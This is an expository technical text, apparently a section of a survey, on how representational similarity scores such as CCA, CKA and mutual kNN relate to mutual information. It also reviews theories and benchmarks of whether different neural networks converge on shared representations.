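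Even with noise, very different functions can have the same mutual information with their input. *The problem of infinite information flow* gives an example with points on a circle. One function rotates every point by a fixed angle, so each output comes from a single input. Another multiplies the position by a whole number and wraps the result around the circle. If that number is 2, each output comes from two inputs. When the inputs are spread evenly and the noise is uniform over one eighth of the circle, the mutual information is 3 bits for both functions. After the rotation, an observer can narrow the input down to one interval covering an eighth of the circle. After the doubling, the observer is left with two intervals on opposite sides of the circle, each covering a sixteenth, and cannot tell which one contains the input.

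Another remedy is to count only usable information, the information that a chosen class of decoders can extract. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that a similarity score based on how well each layer can reconstruct the other never falls when the class of decoders grows. Two layers can therefore differ under linear decoders and match under more flexible ones. Both remedies make the answer depend on a choice of noise level or decoders, and choosing a similarity score involves a similar decision.

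### CCA and jointly Gaussian representations

There is one case in which CCA's correlations determine mutual information exactly. Two representations are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of their units, including sums that combine units from both, follows a normal distribution. In that case,

I(X;Y) = −½ Σᵢ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²),

where the ρᵢ are the canonical correlations.

The formula follows in three steps:

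1. CCA re-codes each layer as a set of canonical variables, the weighted sums that it pairs up across the layers. If no layer has redundant units, this re-coding is invertible and leaves the mutual information unchanged.
2. Each canonical variable correlates only with its partner in the other layer. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero correlation implies independence, so the pairs are independent of each other and their information adds up.
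3. Each pair contributes −½ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²), the value given earlier for two jointly Gaussian activations.

Suppose two layers have canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.5. The first pair contributes −½ log₂(0.19) ≈ 1.20 bits and the second −½ log₂(0.75) ≈ 0.21 bits, a total of 1.41 bits.

The average that CCA studies usually report does not determine this total. The two correlations average 0.7, but two correlations of 0.7 would give only 0.97 bits. Raising the larger correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the average by less than 0.05 but more than doubles the information, to 3.03 bits. Averaging also removes the effect of width. A layer pair with a hundred canonical correlations of 0.5 shares about 21 bits, a hundred times as much as a pair with one such correlation, but both average 0.5. To estimate the information, a researcher would need every correlation, with especially accurate values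 for those close to 1.

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) also connects CCA to information, through the problem of compressing X into a summary T that keeps information about Y. The method minimises I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), where β sets the weight given to information about Y. For jointly Gaussian variables, the best summary is a noisy version of X's canonical variables, and it includes a variable with correlation ρ once β exceeds 1/ρ². In the example above, the variable with correlation 0.9 is included once β exceeds 1.23, and the one with correlation 0.5 once β exceeds 4. As β increases without limit, the information that the summary keeps about Y approaches the total given by the formula.

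Without the Gaussian assumption, the formula can overestimate or underestimate mutual information. Two fair bits that agree 95% of the time have a correlation of 0.9, for which the formula gives 1.20 bits. Their true mutual information is 0.71 bits, and no pair of bits can share more than 1. If x is normally distributed and a coin toss decides whether y equals x or −x, the correlation is 0 and the formula gives 0 bits. But x and y always have the same absolute value, so their mutual information is infinite. Both variables are Gaussian when taken separately, so checking the distribution of each unit is not enough to show that the formula applies.

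If only one of the representations is Gaussian, the formula still gives a lower bound on the mutual information, because the best possible predictor of that representation does at least as well as the best linear one. Real layers often don't meet even this condition. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, so a large share of their activations are exactly zero.

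### HSIC as a test of dependence

HSIC, the quantity that CKA normalises, also has an exact connection to whether two representations share any information, but not to how much they share. It compares their joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent and so shared no information. The kernel assigns each activation vector a list of features, which may be infinitely long, and HSIC is the squared distance between the average features under the two distributions.

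Whether an HSIC of zero establishes independence depends on the kernels. If they are characteristic, meaning that different distributions always have different average features, the true value of HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. The RBF kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth. Kornblith and colleagues state the result for universal kernels, a closely related class whose features can approximate any continuous function.

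A linear kernel is not characteristic because its features are just the activations themselves, so HSIC misses any dependence that leaves the covariances at zero. This is why linear HSIC was zero for A's colour unit and B's shape-and-parity layer in the earlier example. With an RBF kernel, CKA for the same pair is positive, but its size depends on the bandwidth:

| Kernel | CKA | Mutual information |
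|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 bit |
| RBF, σ = 2 | 0.04 | 1 bit |
| RBF, σ = 1 | 0.17 | 1 bit |
| RBF, σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 1 bit |

The RBF scores are all above zero, as the theory requires for dependent variables, but none of them measures how much information there is.

With a finite sample, the standard estimate of HSIC is usually above zero even for independent variables, so statisticians compare it with the values they get after shuffling the pairing. Dependence detected this way would still be weak evidence of convergence. When two networks process the same images, their layers will almost always depend on each other because both depend on the image, even if the networks are untrained. The layers would be independent only if they responded to aspects of the images that are unrelated to each other.

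### When width reaches the number of inputs

Mutual information reaches its ceiling on a finite set of inputs because it ignores every invertible re-coding. CCA ignores only invertible linear maps, but these are enough to cause a similar problem in wide layers. Kornblith and colleagues proved a theorem that applies to every measure with this invariance. Let X and Y be two representations of the same n inputs, both with d units, where d is at least n, and let both matrices have rank n. Then any measure s that is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument satisfies

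s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

for every third representation Z. The measure cannot distinguish X from Y, whatever the two networks have learned.

The proof constructs an invertible linear map A that turns X into Y. If d = n, both matrices are square and invertible, so A = X⁻¹Y, which gives XA = Y. If d is larger than n, Kornblith and colleagues add d − n rows to each matrix to make it square and invertible, then construct A in the same way. Because the measure gives X and XA the same score, it also gives X and Y the same score.

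Each unit's activations on n inputs form a list of n numbers. If two layers each have n linearly independent units, weighted sums of either layer's units can produce any such list. A linear decoder could therefore recover any labelling of the inputs from either layer, including a random one. Subtracting each unit's mean activation lowers the maximum rank by one, so with centred data this already happens at a width of n − 1. All the canonical correlations between two such layers equal 1, and the Gaussian formula would give infinite information.

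CCA can mislead before the width reaches this point. If two unrelated Gaussian layers have 500 units each and are compared on 1,001 inputs, their expected mean squared canonical correlation is 0.5. This matters in practice because some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has examples, as Kornblith and colleagues note. Adding inputs solves the problem if enough are available. SVCCA can avoid it by dropping low-variance directions, which reduces the effective width, but the result then depends on the variance threshold.

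The theorem does not apply to linear CKA or mutual kNN, since both can change under a linear map that stretches some directions more than others. They can therefore distinguish wide layers, but they do so using the scale of activations, which does not affect mutual information. The theorem also does not show that their scores are accurate when the sample is small.

### Scores as agreement between linear decoders

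The results so far connect particular scores to mutual information in special cases. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give several scores a common interpretation in terms of what linear decoders can recover. A decoding task assigns a target value to each of the n inputs, and z is the list of these targets. For each task, they choose the decoder weights w that maximise

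(1/n) z′Xw − ½ [(a/n)‖Xw‖² + b‖w‖²].

The first term of the objective for w rewards outputs that match the targets, a penalises large outputs, and b penalises large weights. The best decoder v for Y is found in the same way. The agreement between the layers on that task is the dot product of the two decoders' outputs, Xw and Yv, and this agreement is averaged over a family of tasks.

The family consists of targets that have unit variance and are uncorrelated from one input to another. An example is to label every input +1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin. Under this assumption, different penalties produce different known measures:

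| Measure | Decoder penalty | What the score reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared canonical correlation, for layers of equal width | Output size | Normalised average agreement |
| Linear CKA | Weight size | Normalised average agreement |
| GULP, a distance based on predictions | Both | Average distance between outputs |
| Effective number of shared dimensions | Weight size, scaled by the layer's variance | Average agreement without normalisation |

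All four measures therefore assume the same tasks but differ in the decoders and in how they compare the outputs. With CCA's penalty, the decoder's output is the ordinary least-squares prediction of the targets z. With CKA's penalty, the output is proportional to XX′z, so the output for a given input is a sum of all the targets, each weighted by how similar its input is to the given one. High-variance directions dominate these similarities and therefore the output.

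In Pair A of the two-bit example, the layers are (3s, c) and (s, 3c), and one possible target is s + c. CKA's decoders produce outputs proportional to 9s + c from one layer and s + 9c from the other. The correlation between these outputs is 0.22, the same as the CKA score. Least squares recovers s + c exactly from both layers. So neither layer is missing information, and the CKA is low because of the limit on the decoder's weights.

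An average over tasks can also hide complete failure on one of them. In Pair B, the layers are (3s, c) and (3s), and linear CKA is 0.99, although no decoder can recover c from the second layer. Harvey and colleagues show how to compute agreement on the best and worst possible tasks from the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the two layers' similarity matrices. Researchers who care about a specific concept could instead measure agreement on that concept alone.

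Decoders can also agree without being accurate, because the score compares their outputs with each other and not with the targets. If two layers each contain a single unit that codes shape, their CKA is 1, even though colour can't be decoded from either. Because CKA is normalised, it doesn't measure how much information can be decoded, so two layers with a CKA of 1 may share one bit or many.

Random targets are unlike most tasks people care about, which give similar inputs similar answers. With random targets, two nearly identical photographs of a dog get opposite labels as often as the same one. In an appendix, Harvey and colleagues sketch a version in which targets vary smoothly across inputs, with a length scale that sets how smoothly, but they leave a full analysis to future work. To use this version, a researcher must first decide which inputs count as similar. Photographs could be compared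 by their pixels, their objects or something else, and networks may differ in which inputs they represent as similar.

Harvey and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the framework. It covers linear regression but not classifiers, and their main results concern a fixed, finite set of inputs. Because the decoders are linear, it does not count information that only a non-linear decoder could extract. It also does not show whether the rest of the network uses the information a decoder can recover.

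Harvey and colleagues also compared decoding with the Procrustes distance, the smallest distance between two sets of activation vectors after rotating or reflecting one of them. If the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised layers is small, the average distance between their decoders' outputs must be small too. The reverse is guaranteed only when the difference between their similarity matrices is concentrated in a few dimensions. For example, if each similarity matrix has a trace of 1 and the Procrustes distance is as large as possible, the average squared distance between outputs is 4/R, where R is the effective number of dimensions in the difference. This is 2 when R = 2 but 0.04 when R = 100, so layers with very different geometry can have a small decoding distance.

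Mutual kNN has a similar interpretation, although Harvey and colleagues do not analyse it. Suppose a decoder predicts each input's target by averaging the targets of its k nearest neighbours in a layer. Over the same random tasks, the normalised average agreement between the predictions from two layers is exactly their mutual kNN score. Each neighbour that the two lists share contributes the same target to both predictions, while the targets of different inputs are uncorrelated and add nothing to the agreement on average.

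Two networks can agree completely about categories and still have a low mutual kNN score, if they arrange the images within each category differently. Suppose a gallery has 1,000 images in ten classes of 100, and in each network an image's ten nearest neighbours are an independent random selection from the other 99 images in its class. The two sets of neighbours would share only about one image on average, so the expected mutual kNN is about 0.10. Yet in both networks the neighbours would identify the class of every image correctly.

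## Mathematical arguments that networks should converge

Several theorems give reasons to expect different networks to have matching representations. Each theorem assumes an idealised learner, task or world, and each predicts a different kind of match, so a similarity score that tests one theorem's prediction may be irrelevant to another's.

### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

Huh and colleagues support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with a derivation about a simplified world, and they offer the result as one candidate for what networks converge to. This world is a sequence of discrete events. Each modality, such as images or text, maps events to observations through a bijection, which gives every event a different observation and so loses no information.

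The learner is contrastive. It sees pairs of observations and learns to tell positive pairs, which occurred close together in time, from negative pairs, which combine two observations at random. It gives each observation a an activation vector f(a), and its output for a pair is the dot product f(a)·f(b). The argument has five steps:

1. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, let P(a) and P(b) be the probabilities of each observation alone, and let q be the share of training pairs that are positive. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the pair is positive are qP(a, b) / [(1 − q)P(a)P(b)].
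2. The logarithm of these odds is log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log [q / (1 − q)]. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The second term is a constant, c.
3. The learner's loss is lowest when its output for every pair equals these log odds, so f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c.
4. Because each observation corresponds to exactly one event, two images occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two captions of those events. The PMI is therefore the same for images, captions and events.
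5. The image learner and the caption learner therefore end up with the same kernel, except that their constants may differ.

Another common training objective, InfoNCE, trains the learner to pick an observation's true partner from a list of candidates. It leads to the same kernel, up to a constant and a change of scale.

Averaging pointwise mutual information over all positive pairs gives the mutual information between nearby observations in one stream of data, not the information that two networks share.

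### A world with two events

Suppose the world has two equally likely events, A and B, each of which tends to persist. The table gives the joint probabilities of the events at two nearby moments.

| Pair | Joint probability | Probability by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.68 bits |
| A, B | 0.1 | 0.25 | −1.32 bits |
| B, A | 0.1 | 0.25 | −1.32 bits |
| B, B | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.68 bits |

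With a constant of 0.32 bits, the kernel's entries are 1 for two matching events and −1 for two different ones. A single unit produces this kernel if its activation is +1 for A and −1 for B. Any learner that reaches the optimum has the same kernel up to the constant, whether it is trained on photographs or captions of the events.

The constant is needed because the two-event kernel would otherwise have a negative eigenvalue, which a table of dot products between activation vectors cannot have. In some worlds no constant is enough. For example, if the events tended to alternate, with joint probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, f(A)·f(B) would have to be larger than both f(A)·f(A) and f(B)·f(B), which is impossible.

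Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the world is smooth enough. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is narrow because it requires that different events never occur together more often than chance. A world where dogs and leads tend to appear together doesn't meet it. A layer also needs enough units to represent the PMI table exactly. If the table for a million events has a rank of 10,000, a layer of 1,000 units can only approximate it.

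### What the derivation predicts for each score

Adding a constant to every entry of a kernel does not change linear CKA, because centring removes the constant. The image and caption learners therefore have identical centred kernels, and the predicted CKA is 1. The distances between inputs are also identical, so RSA on those distances and mutual kNN should equal 1 too. In their experiments, however, Huh and colleagues scaled activation vectors to unit length. This scaling makes the kernel depend on the constant, so even ideal learners could score below 1 if their constants differed.

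The theory therefore predicts much more than shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues' highest mutual kNN score between vision and language models was 0.16, and they left open whether the gap from the maximum of 1 is noise or a real difference. Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) arrange criteria for alignment in a lattice, an ordering from weaker to stronger. They place the convergence that the hypothesis claims at the top and neighbour overlap, the evidence for it, near the bottom.

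A low score does not refute the derivation, because the models in those comparisons do not meet its assumptions. Huh and colleagues' proof covers only contrastive learners, but the language models were trained to predict text, and several of the vision models were trained to classify images or fill in missing patches. Huh and colleagues do cite other work suggesting that predictive learners also pick up co-occurrence statistics.

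They also tested the idea more directly, on colours. From small photographs they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixel colours at most four pixels apart, calculated the PMI of each pair, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with high PMI were close together. They arranged 20 colour words in the same way, using the distances between the words in two language models, one contrastive and one predictive. After rotation and rescaling, all the arrangements looked roughly like a standard map of how people perceive colour. The result fits the theory, but colour is a favourable case, because it has only three dimensions and people name colours according to how they look.

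### When captions merge events

The derivation fails at step 4 if an observation can stand for more than one event. In the two-event world, a caption that describes both events as "something happens" occurs at every moment, so its PMI with itself is log(1/1) = 0. The caption learner's kernel is then constant, and centring reduces it to zero.

A larger world shows partial failure. Let each event have a shape and a colour, with two equally likely values of each, coded s and c and equal to +1 or −1. Shape persists as in the two-event world, and colour persists independently of it. The PMI of two events is then the sum of a shape term and a colour term, and the image learner's centred kernel is

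ss′ + b·cc′,

where s′ and c′ describe the other event and b grows with the persistence of colour. Captions mention only the shape, so the caption learner's kernel is ss′. The CKA between the two is 1/√(1 + b²).

| Chance that nearby events share a colour | b | Information shared by image and caption | CKA | Mutual kNN (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.29 | 1 bit | 0.96 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 bit | 0.71 | Tied neighbours |
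| 98% | 2.81 | 1 bit | 0.34 | 0 |

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover observations that lose information. For example, they note that an image cannot easily convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech." As a starting point for a more general theory, they suggest a limit on how closely a representation with less information can align with a richer one. The limit depends on how much information the two kinds of input share and on each model's capacity.

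By the data-processing inequality, two networks that process their inputs separately cannot share more information than the inputs do. This caps alignment if alignment means shared information, but it does not set a maximum similarity score. In all three worlds in the table, image and caption share 1 bit, half of what the image contains, yet mutual kNN ranges from 0 to 1 across them.

The cap is also hard to calculate for real data. In a gallery of 1,024 images with 1,024 different captions, each caption identifies its image, so image and caption share 10 bits even if the captions are vague. A meaningful cap would have to be calculated over all the images that a caption could describe.

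Huh and colleagues ran a preliminary test on images with very detailed captions. They used a language model to shorten the captions to various lengths and found that alignment with vision models rose with caption length. They had predicted this increase, but longer captions differ from shorter ones in more than the information they carry about the image.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) address a question closer to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities an agent uses to model its observations but does not observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

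Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both agents observe, and let Λ be a latent. Two conditions define a natural latent:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0. Everything the two parts have in common goes through the latent.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines the latent, so H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

Their example is a die of unknown bias rolled 1,000 times, where X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ is the last 500. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁, so the bias satisfies mediation. X₁ and X₂ each give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so it approximately satisfies redundancy. The outcome of the first roll satisfies neither condition, because it can't be determined from X₂, and knowing it leaves X₁ and X₂ dependent.

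The translatability theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

The "if" part holds because any information that both X₁ and X₂ determine is shared between them, and all such information passes through Bob's latent. For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

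The theorem also allows for small errors. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

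The guarantee applies only when a natural latent exists, which is not always the case. An exact natural latent exists only if some feature can be computed from either part of the world alone and the parts are independent given that feature. The theorem also does not show that a learner such as a neural network will represent a natural latent when there is one. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent one, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation.

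No similarity score tests for mediation or redundancy. Those conditions concern how one latent relates to separate parts of the world, while CCA, CKA and mutual kNN compare two networks' activations on the same inputs. Two networks that each store only the outcome of the first roll have a CKA of 1, although that outcome is not a natural latent. Conversely, suppose Alice's layer is a single unit that encodes a natural latent, and Bob's layer has the same unit plus 99 independent units of equal variance. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's layer, as the theorem requires, but linear CKA is only 0.1.

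Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that networks largely converge on common representations, but neighbour overlap does not show that what the networks share is a natural latent. To test that directly, one would try to recover a candidate latent from each part of the input separately, then check whether the parts still depend on each other once the latent is known.

### Hard tasks and minimal networks

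*Contravariance Theory* derives convergence from the difficulty of a task. A hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, so two networks that solve it can differ less. The main theorems cover networks whose layers compute weighted sums and then apply either a rectified linear unit or a smooth version of it. In these theorems, two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus an offset turns one into the other, and strongly aligned if each unit has a counterpart that matches it up to rescaling.

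According to the first theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every unit that the task uses in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the other network. This is because a rectified linear unit creates a kink at the inputs where its value crosses zero. If the next layer uses the unit, the kink appears there too, and no linear map can remove it, so the other network must have a unit with a kink at the same inputs. If a layer has 100 units and any network of that design must use at least 60 of them to solve the task, at least 60% of the units must match.

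Another result, the zippering theorem, assumes weak alignment only at the last layer compared and shows that strong alignment spreads backwards from there. It requires each layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit is redundant. It also allows exceptions, but random parameters would almost never produce one. Training does not choose parameters at random, and the paper leaves open whether training favours the exceptions and whether real networks are close to minimal.

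Real networks are never exactly aligned, so the paper also proves approximate versions, in which an error at the last layer can grow at each step backwards. If the error doubled at each of five layers, its square, which appears in the bound, would grow by a factor of 1,024. The paper does not calculate the growth factors for any real architecture, so it is not known whether the bound guarantees much in practice.

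The theory predicts that a linear map between the networks will fit well and that individual units will match. It does not predict a high CKA or RSA score, because duplicated or rescaled units can make either score low even when the networks match in every way the task requires. A low CKA would therefore not count against the theory, although a near-perfect one would be evidence of weak alignment. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. According to the paper, the residual stream aligns only weakly, and individual units should match only inside the blocks.

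The evidence for matching units is mixed. The paper reproduces a result for AlexNet-like networks that started from different random weights. Linear maps between them fit closely before each layer's nonlinearity, much less well after it, and closely again at the next layer. This supports weak alignment before the nonlinearity. But if every unit had a counterpart equal to a positive multiple of itself, the fit would be just as good after the nonlinearity, so the drop suggests that many units lack one. Li and colleagues found that most units in the middle layers of such networks had no close partner, which also suggests this.

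The theorems also concern two solutions to the same task. *Contravariance Theory* distinguishes this case from the claim that vision and language models converge, since those models learn different tasks, and describes the support for that claim as mostly empirical so far.

### Transducers

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks whether systems that make nearly the same predictions must have similar internal states. He treats a network's model of the world as a transducer, a machine with hidden states that takes actions as input and outputs observations. Its interface, or outward behaviour, is the probability of each sequence of observations given each sequence of actions.

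For example, a machine that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while it receives the action "continue" needs only two states, but a machine with four states can behave identically. Merging the four states in pairs gives the two-state machine, and Cifuentes calls such a simplification a reduction. If every machine with a given interface reduced to the same smallest machine, any two systems with the same behaviour would have a common core. Whether this happens depends on the kind of transducer.

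| Kind of transducer | Is there always a common smallest machine? | Does it survive small differences in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: any hidden states | No | No |
| Linear: states are vectors, updated by linear maps | Yes, up to an invertible linear map | Yes, if a finite number of dimensions is enough and the differences are small |
| Predictive: states add nothing to what past actions and observations predict | Yes | Only if predictions are close after every possible history |

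For standard transducers, Cifuentes describes a simple interface whose implementations have no common smallest machine, even when reductions may be inexact. The smallest linear transducers for similar interfaces do reduce to a common one, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour.

The condition on predictive transducers rules out some systems that behave almost identically. Cifuentes constructs interfaces that are arbitrarily close to a given interface, but whose smallest machines stay far from that interface's smallest machine because their predictions differ greatly after a history that almost never occurs. The same could happen with trained networks, since average loss gives little weight to rare cases.

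Cifuentes predicts that a linear map will translate between the representations of models trained on similar data. An invertible map would give a CCA score of 1 but could give a low CKA score. The CCA prediction also assumes that a layer contains the transducer's state and nothing else. Earlier experiments found states inside transformers that resemble those of predictive transducers, but Cifuentes knows of none that found linear ones.

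### Selection pressures and shared training conditions

The theorems do not establish that training large networks on natural data will produce the representations they describe. Huh and colleagues give three informal reasons why it might:

- Multitask scaling: fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities.
- Capacity: if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to come close to it.
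- Simplicity bias: networks tend to find simple functions that fit the data, and this tendency grows with size.

The multitask argument is more convincing for convergence in information than for convergence in geometry. A task can require a network to represent colour, but it does not fix the scale of the colour unit. The capacity argument works only if the best solutions have matching representations. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) studies an idealised model in which perfect alignment can occur, but most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss are not aligned. Something besides low loss, such as a bias in training, must therefore select the aligned solutions.

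Another objection accepts that networks converge but questions whether the world is the cause. Networks may become similar because they share architectures, training objectives and data that people selected, and the similarity could disappear if those conditions changed. Similarly, in convergent evolution, sharks and dolphins developed similar bodies partly because both swim fast, but also because both inherited a backbone. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water with a very different body.

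Huh and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and that available hardware favours some designs over others. They also say that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge.

The kernel in their derivation depends on the training data, because PMI describes how often observations occur together in that data. In the world of shapes and colours, two learners could both observe the same four kinds of event without loss but have different samples. If nearby events share a colour 80% of the time in one learner's data and 98% of the time in the other's, their kernels are ss′ + cc′ and ss′ + 2.81cc′. The CKA between their representations is then 0.90 instead of 1.

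High similarity between networks trained on overlapping data therefore fits both explanations. Comparing vision models with language models is a better test because their inputs differ more. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so the same human interests shape both kinds of training data.

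## Tests on cases where the right answer is known

The mathematical arguments predict different kinds of match, so researchers need to know what each score responds to in practice. They can test this by applying the scores to representations whose relationship is already known. Nobody knows how much information two trained networks share, so these tests use a substitute, such as layers in the same position, a change that damages performance, or unrelated random numbers.

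### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check. They trained networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the layer of another network that scored as most similar. The right answer is the layer in the same position.

They ran the test on ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The test used nine of each network's ten layers, leaving out the output layer, so a random guess would be right about 11% of the time. They repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers, so a random guess would be right about 8% of the time. Activations can be read at four points in each sublayer, and the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across those points.

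| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% | Not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
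| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% | 70.5–76.5% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% | 80.8–95.8% |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA was almost always right, while CCA and its variants did little better than guessing, or worse. Width is a likely reason, because early layers of these networks have far more units than late ones, and CCA gives higher scores to wider layers when the number of inputs is limited. The Transformer layers all had the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 words and word fragments. Every measure did much better than chance on them, but linear CKA was not the most accurate at any of the four points. At one point it identified 73.6% of layers, compared with 95.2% for the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA's large lead on the convolutional networks therefore doesn't hold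 for networks in general.

Mutual information would fail this test because it is the same for every pair of layers that keep the inputs distinct. A measure passes by responding to differences in geometry between layers rather than to how much information they share.

Kornblith and colleagues also compared CKA with the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each layer of a network. They made a convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers eight times, which lowered its accuracy from 93.9% to 91.3%. According to CKA, more than half of the deeper network's layers were very similar to its last layer. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. In this case, high CKA coincided with layers that added nothing a linear classifier could use for the task.

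### Changes that affect function and changes that do not

A useful measure should respond to changes that alter what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) call these properties sensitivity and specificity in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They compared PWCCA, linear CKA and the Procrustes distance, mainly on versions of BERT, a language model whose base size has 12 layers of 768 units.

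The specificity test used five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed. According to PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such models were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of one model. The Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only once they were four or five positions apart.

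To test sensitivity, they deleted principal directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. At each stage they trained a linear classifier on what remained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable when it changed the representation more than changing the random seed did.

| Measure | Directions deleted before the change is detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
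|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier started at 80% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. By the time CKA detected the damage, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The formulas show why CKA reacts so late. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th principal direction, and suppose only the first m directions remain. The CKA between the original and the reduced layer is

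√(Σ_{i≤m} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²).

The Procrustes distance depends on a similar overlap, but without the squares:

√(Σ_{i≤m} λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ).

Suppose a layer has 768 directions and the variance along the i-th is proportional to 1/i. If a copy of the layer keeps only the 23 highest-variance directions, or 3% of them, its CKA with the original is 0.99, while the Procrustes overlap is 0.72. CKA squares the variances, so low-variance directions barely affect it, even when a task depends on them.

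Ding and colleagues then turned these checks into a benchmark with 30,480 examples. They took the best-performing representation in each set as the reference. They ranked the other representations by how far their performance was from the reference's, ranked them again by their distance from it under each measure, and correlated the two rankings. One set contained 120 representations, from the 12 layers of ten BERT models. Other sets varied the number of deleted directions or used performance on data unlike the training data.

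The Procrustes distance did consistently well, while CCA and CKA were weaker on the sets that varied depth or deleted directions. On some sets, the measures could predict performance on unfamiliar data from activations on familiar data. But on one set, none of the measures did significantly better than chance.

Performance only partly reflects what a representation contains. Two layers can support equally accurate classifiers that make different mistakes, and a measure that detects this difference would score lower as a result. Ding and colleagues therefore expected correlations well below 1 on any single task and looked for measures that did reasonably well on many.

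### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended this approach in *ReSi*, a benchmark that applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests take the known answer from the models' predictions. For the other four, the researchers build groups of models or layers that should differ.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Models with a larger gap in accuracy are less similar |
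| Output difference | Models whose individual predictions differ more are less similar |
| Label randomisation | Models trained with the same share of random labels are more similar to each other than to the rest |
| Shortcuts | Models trained with equally reliable shortcuts are more similar to each other than to the rest |
| Augmentation | Models trained with the same amount of image or text alteration are more similar to each other than to the rest |
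| Layer order | Nearby layers of a network are more similar than distant ones |

The shortcut test comes closest to measuring whether two networks have learned the same features. The researchers add an artificial feature, the shortcut, to each training example. The shortcut always reveals the correct label for one group of models, does so less reliably for others, and is random for another group. The researchers compare the models on test data with random shortcuts. A model that relied on the shortcut and one that ignored it should have different representations, even though both were trained on the same underlying examples.

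The known answers depend on assumptions that can be false. For instance, the *ReSi* paper acknowledges that two models may make different predictions because of their final classifiers rather than their representations. The known answers can also conflict. Under the first test, two models with the same accuracy should count as similar, but under the second they should count as different if they make different errors.

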